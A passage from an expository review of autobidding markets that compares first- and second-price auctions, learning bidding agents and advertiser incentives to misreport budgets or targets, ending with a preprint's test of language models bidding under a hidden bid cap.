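| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 has a true budget of 20, and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49. When both report honestly, the multipliers are 0.7 and 0.91, and advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1. If advertiser 1 instead states a budget of 10, the multipliers become 1 and about 0.22, and it wins queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1. The paper gives advertiser 2's budget as 40 in one place, but uses 49 everywhere else, including in the calculations. It also misprints some of the queries won, but the inequalities show which ones it means.

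This second outcome is not the only possible one after the false report, although the paper claims it is. With multipliers of 0.54 and 1.1, advertiser 1 wins only query 1, worth 2.1. It pays 1.1 and cannot afford query 2, which would cost 22. Advertiser 2 wins the other three queries for 48.6 and cannot afford to add query 1, which would cost another 1.13. Neither agent can do better, so this is also an equilibrium.

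The paper's appendix assumes that no multiplier is above 1, which is meant to rule out this case. The model has no such cap, and adding one would not rule out the case. Multipliers of 0.49 and 1 divide the queries in the same way, and advertiser 2 then has money left but cannot raise its bids.

The example still shows that the second-price auction fails AIC as defined, because the honest report can lead to 42.1 and the false one to 72.1, but it doesn't show that the advertiser is sure to gain. The continuous model is a better basis for the theorem, although the paper's construction of a market in that model also contains an algebra error. The proof needs a certain density of queries at each ratio, and the correct formula makes this density negative for ratios between about 0.2 and 1.8. The market with 7,500 clicks doesn't have this problem and is enough to prove the result.

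### Why most auctions fail and one passes

Alimohammadi and colleagues show that, in the continuous model, first-price and second-price auctions produce the same allocations and payments, as long as a losing agent keeps bidding up to its own limit. The agent pays nothing for those losing bids. Winners in a first-price auction pay their own bids, but an agent that can set each bid separately will bid just enough to beat its rival on the queries it wants. It therefore pays the rival's bid, as it would in a second-price auction. In both formats, it wants the queries with the most value per dollar. Under these conditions, the shop can gain from the same lie in either format.

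Their most general theorem covers truthful auctions that always sell the query, treat bidders alike, and don't change who wins when all bids are multiplied by the same number. These auctions may be random, for example by giving the higher bidder only a better chance of winning. None of them is AIC when at least two advertisers have budgets, or at least two have targets.

The proof assumes that an auction is AIC and derives a contradiction. With two bidders, the probability of winning depends only on the ratio of their bids, and the agents' equilibrium is again determined by one number, the ratio of their multipliers. AIC would require this number to move in the right direction for every possible pattern of values. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that if one advertiser bids b and the other bids 1, the first one's expected payment would then have to be α(1 + b) for some constant α. In a truthful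 auction the payment rule determines the probability of winning, which here would be α log b plus a constant. That is negative when b is small enough, which is impossible for a probability.

The theorem assumes that the auction always sells the query, so it does not cover auctions with a minimum price, which real platforms use. It leaves open whether a well-chosen minimum could restore honest reporting.

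First-price auctions pass the test when agents have to bid uniformly. In the simplest case, where agents have targets, each one bids its target times its chance of a sale, whatever its rivals bid. If one advertiser states a lower target, only its own bids fall, so it may lose queries but can't gain any.

With budgets, rivals do respond, but never in a way that rewards understating. Suppose two sets of multipliers both keep every advertiser within its budget. If each advertiser instead uses the higher of its two multipliers, it pays no more per query than it did in the set that multiplier came from. Its rivals bid at least as much as they did in that set, so it wins no more queries and stays within budget. There is therefore one highest set of affordable multipliers. Alimohammadi and colleagues, extending a result by Conitzer and colleagues, show that this set is the only equilibrium.

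If advertiser 1 raises its stated budget, the old multipliers are still affordable, so every multiplier in the new equilibrium is at least as high as before. The other advertisers pay at least as much for each query and cannot win more of them, so only advertiser 1 can gain. A second-price auction doesn't work this way, because one agent's higher multiplier raises another's costs and may force it to give up queries.

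An agent can do better than uniform bidding in a first-price auction, so an advertiser may try to avoid bidding uniformly, for example by splitting its campaign.

### When the two advertisers want similar things

Honesty can also be safe for two advertisers in both first-price and second-price auctions. It is enough that, when the queries are sorted by increasing v₁/v₂, advertiser 2's value never falls and the ratio rises at a steady or slowing rate. Both advertisers then value the same queries most.

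The condition works because it rules out a sparse stretch in the middle. Let f(r) be the density of queries at ratio r, weighted by advertiser 2's value. If this density never falls as r rises, then L₁(r) is at most r²f(r)/2. Raising r by 1% therefore increases L₁ by at least 2%, which outweighs the 1% increase in the factor r. The left side of the equation therefore falls as r rises, so the equation has one solution, and a larger budget always wins more. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove a weaker version, in which the density may fall as long as the ratio f(r)/L₂(r) does not.

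They conclude that advertisers have little reason to lie when competition is intense on every query, and that first-price auctions tend to be AIC in practice. The theorem only partly supports this, since it covers two advertisers and the paper has no data on how real advertisers' values compare. The click market fails the condition because most clicks are nearly worthless to the shop, a few hundred are very valuable, and few are in between. A specialist shop bidding against a general retailer could easily face a similar spread of click values.

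### Would the agents settle there?

The shop's gain depends on how the agents adjust their bids after it changes its stated budget. Suppose they start at the equilibrium with 26 sales and the shop cuts its stated budget to $100. At 20 cents a click, $100 buys only 500 clicks, so sales drop to 22.5. To stay within the budget, the shop's agent cuts its multiplier from $6.67 to $5. The shop's bids set the retailer's prices, so the retailer's clicks become cheaper and its agent has $45 left over. The retailer's agent uses that money to bid more, which raises the shop's price per click and reduces its clicks further.

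If each agent keeps raising its multiplier when it underspends and lowering it when it overspends, at similar speeds, the market moves to the equilibrium with 19.4 sales and never reaches the one with 28.5. By lying, the shop has ended up with about a quarter fewer sales than it would have had with an honest report.

This holds for other numbers too. The left side of the equation, r × L₂(r) / L₁(r), is advertiser 1's spending divided by advertiser 2's. Where misreporting helps an advertiser, this ratio rises with r. If r drifts slightly above its equilibrium value, advertiser 1 spends too much relative to its rival. Its agent then lowers its multiplier relative to the rival's, and r rises further. A slight drift downwards grows in the same way. So with two advertisers and agents of this kind, the market moves away from the equilibria where understating helps. The same argument applies to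 targets.

These equilibria count under AIC because each agent is doing the best it can in them. They are enough to disprove AIC but are poor evidence that a real advertiser facing one rival should lie.

A temporary overstatement looks more tempting. Suppose the shop is stuck at the equilibrium with 22.2 sales. If it raises its budget from $120 to $125, the only remaining equilibrium has a threshold below 1%, and the agents move towards it. The shop can then return to $120 and keep 36.2 sales a day. The AIC model rules this out because each advertiser reports only once and can never exceed its true budget. But a real shop might well accept being $5 over budget for a few days.

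The model also assumes that each agent knows the value and cost of every query. Alimohammadi and colleagues defend this by arguing that agents learn both through repeated auctions. But an advertiser that wants to profit from a lie also needs to know about its rival, and a small error can lose it many sales. If the shop states a budget of $60, the middle equilibrium gives it about 30 sales. At $57.50 that equilibrium no longer exists, and the only one left gives the shop about 12.

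### Comparing like with like

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that AIC is too strict because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of a lie. In the click market, honesty fails this test because its worst result is 22.2 and the lie's best is 34.3. The lie also fails when tested against honesty, because its worst result is 19.4 and honesty's best is 36.2, so the test cannot rank the two reports.

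Liaw and Zhu propose two replacements. An auction is risk-averse AIC (RAIC) if the worst outcome of an honest report is at least as good as the worst outcome of any false one. It is optimistic AIC (OAIC) if the same holds for the best outcomes. They consider only understated targets, because an overstated target could lead the agent to violate the true one.

The second-price auction passes both tests for tCPA advertisers, and does so for any number of advertisers if agents may bid any amount on each query. The proof of the risk-averse version starts from an honest advertiser's worst equilibrium, then lowers its reported target and constructs a new equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, one agent bids so much on each query that no other agent could afford to win it, while the losing bids keep the price affordable for the winner. The advertiser wins no query that it didn't already win, so its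 worst outcome after lying is no better than before.

These equilibria are a bit artificial. Bidding an enormous amount costs nothing in a second-price auction if the second-highest bid is low, but real bidding software has little reason to do it.

Liaw and Zhu's result for uniform bidding is more convincing, although they prove it only for two advertisers. In each equilibrium, advertiser 1 wins the first k queries when they are ranked by v₁/v₂. Suppose it lowers its target and can no longer afford all k. If it drops to k − 1, it cannot afford to add another. The proof repeats this step with fewer queries, also checking advertiser 2's limits, until it reaches an equilibrium. There is always one in which advertiser 1 wins k queries or fewer.

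Liaw and Zhu's theorem also shows that there is a mistake in the appendix to Alimohammadi and colleagues' paper. In a second example there, which uses targets instead of budgets, advertiser 1 can end up with only one query if it states a target of 0.6. Alimohammadi and colleagues claim that it is certain to win two if it states 0.4. But the theorem implies that there must also be an equilibrium at 0.4 in which it wins at most one. In one such equilibrium, the multipliers are 0.4 and 1.7 and advertiser 1 wins nothing.

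Liaw and Zhu leave out advertisers that have only budgets. Unlike a target, a budget sets no minimum for an agent's bids, so an advertiser's best equilibrium is one where it bids without limit and everyone else bids zero. Its worst is the reverse. Neither equilibrium depends on the stated budgets, so comparing the two doesn't show whether it helps to report a budget honestly. The comparison is meaningful in the click market only because both agents spend their whole budgets.

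An advertiser with a running campaign is already in one equilibrium and wants to know which equilibrium would follow if it reported a different budget or target. It may not care about the best or worst possible equilibrium.

In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang construct a second-price market where every bidder has a return target and one bidder gains by cutting its stated tCPA. They follow the agents from one equilibrium to the next. At first, the bidder that lies shares an item with a second bidder. When it lowers its bids, the second bidder and a third lower theirs too. This reduces the costs of a fourth bidder, which raises its own bids and makes other items more expensive for the second and third. The second bidder ends up with more of a different item and, to stay within its target, gives up part of the shared one, so the bidder that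 lied has a larger share than before. The agents reach this result by ordinary adjustment, so the objection about unstable equilibria doesn't apply. However, this constructed example doesn't show how often such chains occur. In simulated markets, Li and Tang often found a large gap between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium, and some advertisers won nothing in one and a lot in another. The gap seemed to shrink in markets with more competition. On bidding data from a large ad platform, their algorithm kept returning nearly the same equilibrium, but the results were sensitive to small changes in the estimated values.

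Misreporting may also reduce the total value that the market produces. Economists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Alimohammadi and colleagues report that when the stated limits are fixed, the known figure is 2 for both first-price and second-price auctions, so the agents achieve at least half of what is possible. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023), Feng, Lucier and Slivkins let advertisers choose their stated budgets strategically in first-price auctions and prove a bound of 4, so the market produces at least a quarter of the possible value even if nobody reports honestly. Comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of misreporting, because the advertisers in the second model also care about the money they keep. The bound of 4 is also a worst case, so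 typical losses may be much smaller.

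## Agents that learn: first-price and second-price auctions trade places

Unlike the agents in the click market, real bidding software has to bid to learn what each query will cost. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that learn this way in a simpler market, with no budgets or targets. Two principals want the same item, such as a click, and their agents compete for it in a long series of auctions. Each principal reports a single value for the item to its agent, which tries to maximize profit at that value. The true values never change, and an agent never bids above its principal's report.

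In this market, a principal with a learning agent does best to report honestly in the first-price auction but can gain by lying in the second-price auction. The reverse is true for people who bid directly.

### The multiplicative-weights rule

Most of the simulations use multiplicative weights, the learning rule from the matching-pennies example. If bids are in whole cents, the agent works as follows:

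1. It gives every allowed bid a weight of 1.
2. It picks a bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the auction, it calculates the profit u that each allowed bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid.
4. It multiplies each bid's weight by e^(ηu) and goes back to step 2.

The learning rate η is small, typically around 1/√T for a series of T auctions. Suppose a click is worth $1 to the agent and its rival bids 30 cents in a second-price auction. Every bid above 30 cents would have earned 70 cents. If η is 0.1, the weights on those bids grow by about 7%, and the weights on bids below 30 cents stay the same. After 100 auctions like this, the agent is about 1,100 times as likely to pick any given bid above 30 cents as any given bid below it.

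In a first-price auction, a bid of 31 cents would have earned 69 cents and a bid of 90 cents only 10, so the weight on the first bid grows by 7% and the weight on the second by 1%. Lower winning bids therefore gain more weight in a first-price auction, while the weights on all winning bids grow by the same percentage in a second-price auction.

### The losing agent stops learning

Suppose a click is worth $1 to one principal and 50 cents to the other, and both report their values honestly to their agents. If the agents bid these values in a second-price auction, the agent with the $1 value would win every click and pay 50 cents each. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, that agent wins almost every click but pays only about 27 cents on average.

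Both agents start by bidding at random. The strong agent wins every time it bids above 50 cents and sometimes loses when it bids less, so the weights on its lower bids grow more slowly. After a short time it almost never bids 50 cents or less. From then on, the weak agent loses whatever it bids and earns zero, so step 4 multiplies every weight by 1 and the weak agent's probabilities stop changing. It keeps bidding anything from 0 to 50 cents, and those bids set the price that the strong agent pays.

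If the weak agent had learned nothing, its bids would average 25 cents. The actual average is slightly higher because higher bids did better in the few early auctions it could win. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the strong agent's average price stays below 50 cents however long the auctions continue. Another common learning rule, which adds random noise to each bid's past record and picks the best, gave an average price of about 26 cents.

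The weak agent still satisfies the no-regret guarantee, because no fixed bid would have earned it more than zero against the strong agent's actual bids. Bidding 50 cents is the weak agent's dominant strategy, but it has no evidence that bidding 50 cents is better than bidding 10.

The result depends on how fast the two agents learn. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extends it to almost any truthful auction that doesn't use randomness, as long as the loser learns no faster than the winner. The winner takes roughly 1/η auctions to stop bidding low, where η is its learning rate. During that time the loser gets useful evidence, and how much it learns depends on the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's. If that ratio grows without limit as the number of auctions increases, the loser does learn to bid its full value in a second-price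 auction. But nobody knows in advance which agent will lose. If the learning rates are set before the principals' values are drawn from the same distribution, the loser fails to learn this at least half the time.

### Why the weaker principal exaggerates

A principal that values a click at 40 cents and competes with one that values it at 50 would lose almost every auction if it reported its true value. If it reports $1 instead, the agents behave as in the simulation above. Its agent wins almost every click at an average of 27 cents, for a profit of about 13 cents per click. The principal overpays whenever the rival's agent bids more than 40 cents, but the cheaper clicks more than make up for this.

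The same exaggeration would lose money against a rival that bid its full 50 cents. It is profitable here because the rival's agent never learns to bid that much consistently, and only if the principal's true value is above the average price. A principal that valued a click at 20 cents but reported $1 would lose about 7 cents per click.

Larger lies work better because a higher report makes the strong agent abandon low bids sooner. The weak agent then has less chance to learn that higher bids are worthwhile, and the average price falls towards 25 cents. The rival would gain nothing by reporting more than $1 in response, because its agent would then pay the other agent's bids, which would average at least 50 cents, and the click is worth only 50 cents to the rival.

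Kolumbus and Nisan find a range of equilibria in the meta-game. In each, one principal exaggerates as much as it can and the other reports any value below a limit, which is a little less than twice the exaggerator's true value. The losing principal earns nothing whatever it reports, so its report is unpredictable. The auctioneer's revenue is close to half of that report, so it is unpredictable too. The clicks may also go to the principal that values them less, as they do in this example.

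### Why honesty works in the first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the strong agent keeps learning after it starts to win. With a value of $1, it earns 10 cents from a bid of 90 cents and 40 cents from a bid of 60 cents, so it lowers its bid as long as it still wins. If it bids below 50 cents, the weak agent can win at a profit and learns to bid more. In the simulations, both agents end up bidding close to 50 cents, and the strong agent wins almost every click.

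The agents therefore turn the principals' reports into something like a second-price auction. The principal with the higher report wins and pays about the lower report. If a principal values a click at 40 cents but reports $1 against a rival's report of 50 cents, it now loses about 10 cents per click. Against the same rival, a principal that values a click at $1 pays about 50 cents whether it reports $1 or 60 cents, and doesn't get the click if it reports 45 cents. Neither can gain by lying, except by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer.

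The no-regret property alone does not guarantee this. Suppose both values are $1 and the agents always bid the same amount, which is 0, 46, 64 or 73 cents, each a quarter of the time. A coin toss decides the winner. Each agent earns about 27.1 cents per auction, while the best fixed bid, 47 cents, would earn 26.5, so neither agent has any regret. But the auctioneer receives less than 46 cents on average for a click worth $1 to both bidders. Two no-regret agents could reach this result by following a fixed schedule of bids and switching to ordinary learning if the other deviates.

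Kolumbus and Nisan exclude such schedules by considering mean-based agents, which rarely choose a bid whose past record is much worse than another's. Multiplicative weights is one example. A mean-based agent would soon stop bidding 0 in this pattern, because a bid of 1 cent would have earned almost twice as much. Once both agents have dropped that bid, 46 becomes the lowest bid, and 47 does better than 46. The lowest bids keep rising in this way until they are within two cents of the lower reported value. The strong agent also has no reason to bid more than one cent above that value, since that bid already wins every time.

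### What still depends on convergence

Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem applies only if the agents' behaviour converges, meaning that the overall frequency of each pair of bids settles close to a fixed value after a small initial part of the series. The individual bids may keep changing. They conjecture that the theorem holds for multiplicative-weights agents without this assumption. Their simulations support the conjecture, although agents with equal values converged very slowly.

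*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves part of the conjecture. If at least two bidders share the highest value, mean-based agents play an equilibrium in almost every round in the long run. If only one bidder has the highest value, the more usual case, they may not. The counterexample uses a rule that always picks the bid with the best past record. That rule is mean-based but not necessarily no-regret, so the counterexample doesn't disprove the conjecture about multiplicative weights.

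Two papers from 2026 avoid the convergence assumption by studying other kinds of agents. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies online gradient ascent, which shifts the bidding probabilities in small steps toward higher profit. If the two bidders with the highest values both use it, average revenue ends up at most two bid steps below the second-highest value. The case for honest reporting should hold for these agents to within a few cents. In June 2026, Ahunbay and colleagues still listed the standard form of multiplicative weights as an open problem.

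*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives a similar revenue result for agents with a stronger guarantee. Such an agent could not have gained by replacing one of its bids with another throughout, for example by bidding 40 cents every time it bid 30. The number of auctions needed is at most proportional to k⁵/ε², where k is the number of bid levels and ε is the tolerance. For bids in whole cents up to $1, k⁵ alone is ten billion. The paper's simulations converged faster than this bound, but a guarantee that may take billions of auctions is little help to an advertiser with a month-long campaign.

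These results also assume that principals don't pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that principals with mean-based agents in a first-price auction would prefer to pay each other if they could.

### Two ad slots and implicit collusion

Search engines sell several ad slots at once. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations with two slots, the first-price auction no longer encourages honesty. In their example, the top slot brings one click per round and the bottom slot half a click. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each bidder pays its own bid per click. A click is worth $1 to each principal, so the two slots are worth $1.50 per round in total, regardless of who gets which.

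When both principals report honestly, their agents raise their bids almost together. Once the bids pass 50 cents, an agent does better by dropping its bid to zero, because it then gets the bottom slot for free and earns 50 cents. The bids then start climbing again. On average, each principal earns 52 cents per round and the auctioneer gets 46. Without communicating, the agents do slightly better than in the auction's only Nash equilibrium, where each principal would earn 50 cents.

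The principals can do much better by misreporting:

| Reported values | First principal's profit | Second principal's profit | Auctioneer's revenue | Auctioneer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | $0.52 | $0.52 | $0.46 | 31% |
| As high as possible, and $0.54 | $0.83 | $0.50 | $0.17 | 11% |

In the second row, which is an equilibrium of the meta-game, the principals keep 89% of the value. The second principal's low report makes its agent give up the top slot once bids reach 27 cents, so the first principal's agent rarely has to bid more than that. The first principal's very high report makes the second agent bid zero almost all the time, so that agent gets the bottom slot nearly free. Kolumbus and Nisan call this implicit collusion. The principals don't need an agreement, because each report is the best response to the other.

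The principals still have to settle who takes which role. Each would prefer to be the one that exaggerates, but if both report $4, the bids climb as high as $2 and both lose money.

The auctioneer's 11% share is also less certain than it looks. If the first principal reports $10, then under Kolumbus and Nisan's formulas the second earns about 50.7 cents by reporting 54 cents and 50.2 cents by reporting honestly. If the second principal gave up that half cent and reported honestly, the auctioneer's share would roughly double, to 21%. The formulas are based on a pattern Kolumbus and Nisan saw in the simulated bids. They match the simulated profits closely, but there is no proof that the agents must follow that pattern.

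### The auction and the agent together

Whether honesty pays depends on the combination of auction and agent. The table sets the learning agents beside people who bid directly and Alimohammadi and colleagues' agents with budgets:

| Who bids | Is honesty best in a second-price auction? | Is honesty best in a first-price auction? |
|---|---|---|
| A person, directly and for profit | Yes | No |
| Agents with budgets that bid uniformly | No | Yes |
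| Agents with budgets that set each bid separately | No | No |
| Multiplicative-weights agents, one item | No | Yes, if their bids converge |
| Multiplicative-weights agents, two slots | No, in simulations | No, in simulations |

The agents with budgets differ from the learning agents in both their goals and their knowledge, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters. But a budget links queries, because money spent on one can't be spent on another, and the one-item model has no such link.

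Other learning rules can reverse the result again. Aggarwal and colleagues describe experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz and by Rawat with Q-learning agents, which update their estimate only for the action they took. These agents colluded in first-price auctions and learned to bid their true values in second-price auctions.

What agents learn also depends on whether the same one always loses. Feng and colleagues found that no-regret agents learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions when their values change at random in every round. An agent that loses one round may have the higher value in the next, so it keeps getting evidence about which bids are best. Real ad auctions probably fall between these cases. Deng and colleagues give the example of a few large travel companies that have stable values and repeatedly compete for the same hotel searches. But many auctions involve changing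 groups of advertisers, and Kolumbus and Nisan expect the auctioneer's losses in those auctions to be smaller than in their simulations.

### Adding randomness to the second-price auction

Aggarwal and colleagues show that an auctioneer can get learning agents to bid their true values again by using a strictly truthful auction, in which bidding one's value earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rival does. The second-price auction isn't strictly truthful because all losing bids earn the same, which gives a losing agent no difference in earnings to learn from.

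Their example of a strictly truthful auction picks one of the two bidders at random, ignoring the bids. With values between 0 and $1, it gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to its bid, so a chosen bidder that bids 50 cents wins half the time. The matching payment rule is equivalent to drawing a random price between 0 and $1 and selling at that price if the bid is at least that high. A bidder with a value of 50 cents that bids only 20 misses every profitable sale at a price between 20 and 50 cents. Its agent can therefore learn that bidding 50 is better than bidding 20, even against a rival that would always outbid it in a second-price auction.

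The auctioneer can use this auction with a small probability q and run a second-price auction otherwise. Mean-based agents then learn to bid whatever value their own principals report, regardless of what the other principals report. The principals face a truthful auction again, and the most they can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the series gets longer.

The random auction loses revenue because it sometimes sells to the lower bidder, or to nobody. Aggarwal and colleagues measure the loss against the revenue from a second-price auction with truthful bids. If q is small, agents learn slowly and the auctioneer loses revenue for about √T/q auctions, while a large q loses revenue on about qT random auctions. Setting q to about T^(−1/4) minimizes the total loss, which then grows like T^(3/4). The researchers prove that no truthful auction can do better if its rules stay the same throughout.

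The auctioneer can reduce this to about √T by using only the random auction at first and then switching permanently to the second-price auction. It has to fix the date of the switch in advance, because agents might otherwise gain by bidding in a way that changes it. Ignoring constants, over a million auctions the auctioneer would lose the equivalent of about 32,000 sales with fixed rules and 1,000 with one switch. Without any randomness, the auctioneer in the first example keeps losing 23 cents on every click.

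But those constants can be large. With Δ bid levels, the bound for the two-stage method is proportional to Δ²√T. For bids in whole cents up to $1, Δ²√T exceeds T until about 100 million auctions have run, so the bound guarantees nothing in a shorter series. Much of the delay comes from teaching agents to distinguish bids that differ by a single cent. An auctioneer that only needs bids within a few cents of the true values could switch sooner.

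The repair also covers only agents that maximize profit without a budget or target. Aggarwal and colleagues' proof doesn't extend to agents with budgets, because it relies on each agent learning to bid its reported value, and an agent with a budget often has to bid less. Alimohammadi and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a similar repair for these agents, since it applies only to auctions that always sell the item.

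## Is honesty optimal whenever the agent is loyal?

The agents described so far all pursue the goals their principals state, yet principals benefit from honesty in only some auctions. A single-author preprint from July 2026 proposes as a general rule that honesty is a principal's best choice exactly when its agent is loyal. A loyal agent picks the available action that best serves the goal it was told, given how the others play.

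The preprint also claims that this rule unifies the existing results on autobidding. The rule is correct as long as the other agents don't change their behaviour, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. But in most of those results the other agents do change their behaviour, and then the agent's loyalty is not enough to make honesty optimal.

### Within-range regret

Suppose a principal has true information s and reports p to its agent, which then takes the action a(p). The principal can't act in the market itself, so it can bring about only the actions its agent would take in response to some report. These are the agent's reachable actions.

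Let U(a) be the principal's expected payoff from action a, calculated with the true s. The other agents' actions stay fixed at what they would be if every other principal were honest. The agent's within-range regret is

W = (the highest U(a) among all reachable actions) − U(a(s))

This is how much better the principal could do with the best reachable action than with the action that an honest report produces.

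The preprint's main theorem is that W is also the most the principal can gain by lying. The reachable actions are exactly the ones that some report leads to, so the best report gives the same payoff as the best reachable action. Subtracting the honest payoff from each gives the theorem. Honest reporting is therefore optimal if W is zero, but some lie does better if W is positive.

The proof uses nothing specific to auctions, so the theorem holds in any market where the other agents' actions stay fixed. The theorem is almost a restatement of the definitions, but a principal can use it to identify what to check, namely whether the other agents' actions do stay fixed.

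Ordinary regret compares an agent's action with every possible action, including those that no report would produce. Within-range regret can't be larger than this, and in 60,000 randomly generated games it was smaller in 58% and zero in 20%. A principal with a badly performing agent may therefore have no reason to lie, because no report it could make would correct the agent. Zero within-range regret means only that the principal may as well be honest, and the agent may still be useless. For example, an agent that bids 50 cents whatever it is told has no within-range regret and counts as loyal under the preprint's definition.

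The shoe shop's table of four searches gives an example of positive regret. Suppose each sale is worth $15 to the shop, which cares about profit and honestly enters $15 as its tCPA. The agent buys all four groups of clicks and gets 21 sales for $250, a profit of $65. If the shop enters $8 instead, the agent stops after "running shoes" and the profit is $115, the most any target can achieve. The difference, $50, is the agent's within-range regret. Rivals' bids are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from correcting for an agent that maximizes sales when the shop wants profit.

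### A cap that rewards exaggeration

An agent with the right goal can also have positive regret if something changes its bids afterwards. The preprint's main example is a cap on bids in a first-price auction. A principal values an item at 200, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300 and earns 200 − b if it wins, so the expected payoff is (200 − b) × b/300, which is highest at a bid of 100. In general, the best bid is half the value, so an agent that knows this rule will bid half of whatever value its principal reports.

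The cap leaves bids up to 40 alone and counts only 40% of anything above that. It turns a bid of 100 into 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. The agent doesn't know about the cap and can't allow for it, but the principal can allow for it by reporting a higher value:

| Reported value | Agent's bid | Bid after the cap | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (honest) | 100 | 64 | 29.0 |
| 300 | 150 | 84 | 32.5 |
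| 380 | 190 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 560 | 280 | 136 | 29.0 |
| 600 | 300 | 144 | 26.9 |

A report of 380 gets the principal the bid it would have made without the cap, but any report between 200 and 560 does better than the truth. A report above 560 does worse, because the principal wins more often but pays too much.

The incentive to lie grows quickly with the principal's value. A bid that differs from the best one by d costs the principal d²/300. For values above 80, the cap makes an honest principal's bid too low by 0.3 × (value − 80). The bid is 6 too low at a value of 100, for a loss of 0.12, and 36 too low at a value of 200, for a loss of 4.32. A principal with a value of 80 or less has no reason to lie, because its agent never bids more than 40.

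### The three-way conflict

The preprint proves that a limit on an agent can't have all three of these properties:

- It binds, meaning that an honest report no longer produces the action that was best before the limit.
- It keeps honesty optimal.
- It leaves the best action reachable through some report.

The proof assumes that there is a single best action and that the limit adds no new actions. If the best action is still reachable under the limit, it is also the best of the remaining actions, so honesty is optimal only if the honest report produces it. In that case, the limit doesn't bind.

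Honesty isn't optimal in the example because the cap binds but leaves the bid of 100 reachable. A hard cap, which turns every bid above 40 into 40, makes that bid unreachable. An honest report then results in a bid of 40 and a payoff of 21.3. No report can do better, so the principal has no reason to lie, but its payoff is 12.0 lower than in a market without the cap.

A limit can also fall between these two cases. Suppose the original cap applies but the form rejects reported values above 300. The best the principal can do is report 300, which gives it 32.5. An honest principal still loses 4.32 because of the cap. It could recover 3.47 of this by exaggerating, but not the other 0.85. The preprint calls this a conservation law, because making more of the honest principal's loss recoverable always strengthens its reason to lie. Separating the two amounts helps a designer, who might otherwise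 count the 3.47 as a loss caused by the cap and overlook that informed principals will avoid it by exaggerating.

This also means a cap like the one in the example is a poor way to hold down bids. Principals who know about it can get around it, so it mainly disadvantages those who report honestly. The preprint extends the argument to safety limits on language models in general but doesn't measure the effect of any real ones.

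### Limits the agent can take into account

The result changes if the agent takes the hard cap into account when it optimizes. If it is told a value of 200, it chooses the best bid within the cap of 40, which is 40. Its principal loses money because of the cap but can't do better by reporting a different value.

The preprint proves that honesty is optimal under any limit if the agent always picks the best allowed action for the value it was told. An honest report then produces the best allowed action for the true value, so within-range regret is zero. The reason to lie comes from limits that change the agent's choice after it has optimized.

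An agent that knows the softer cap's formula can submit 190 when it is told 200. The cap turns this into 100, and honesty is optimal again. By the preprint's definition, the cap then no longer binds. The agent has undone the cap for the principal's benefit, which defeats the cap's purpose if the designer wanted lower bids. A designer who wants both lower bids and honest reports has to rule out the higher bids and tell the agent which ones remain.

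### A test on 25 language models

The preprint tests the bid-cap example on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model bid for a client against a rival whose bid was drawn uniformly between 0 and 300. The instructions told the model to maximize the client's expected surplus, which is the value minus the price, weighted by the chance of winning. They did not mention the cap, which the test program applied to the model's bid afterward.

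Each model received 25 reported values, from 50 to 650 in steps of 25. The program then found the best report for each of five clients, whose true values were 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. Regret was the payoff from that report minus the payoff from an honest one.

Average regret was positive for every model. Seventeen of them bid half of the reported value every time, up to a maximum of 300, so each had an average regret of 5.79. The best report for their clients averaged 1.76 times the true value, rising from 1.25 times for a client with a value of 100 to twice the value for clients at 250 and 300. The other eight models' average regrets ranged from 2.24 to 5.77. The lowest figures came from smaller models that bid less accurately, and a model that bids too much can accidentally undo part of the cap.

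We can learn little about language models from these numbers, because the cap was invented for the test. A one-line program that bids half of what it is told would also have produced the 5.79. The test does show that most of these models can solve a simple bidding problem when the prompt describes it clearly. It doesn't show that any agent on the market works under a cap like this one. It also doesn't show that people would find the best exaggeration, since the test found it by trying all 25 reports and comparing them using the true payoffs.

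A version with second-price rules illustrates the theory better, because without a cap the client would have no reason to lie. Five models, one from each company, bid the value reported to them. With the cap, the client gained by exaggerating at four of the five true values, and the best report averaged 1.54 times the true value. At the fifth value, 300, the client gained nothing because its agent was already bidding the maximum.

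To make the same five models optimize within a limit, the preprint also gave each one a menu of four bids (a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reported value) and asked which was best for the client. Four models picked half, which made honesty optimal. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, usually picked three quarters. Its regret was 9.39, and its client would have done best to report about two thirds of the true value. So an agent that picks the wrong bid can give its client a reason to understate as well as to exaggerate.

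The menu comparison isn't quite fair, because the menu contains bids that the cap would have reduced, and picking from four options is easier than working around a formula. When the preprint instead gave the models the formula for the cap, the results split:

| Model | Regret when it didn't know about the cap | Regret when it knew the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.09 |
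| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 14.1 |

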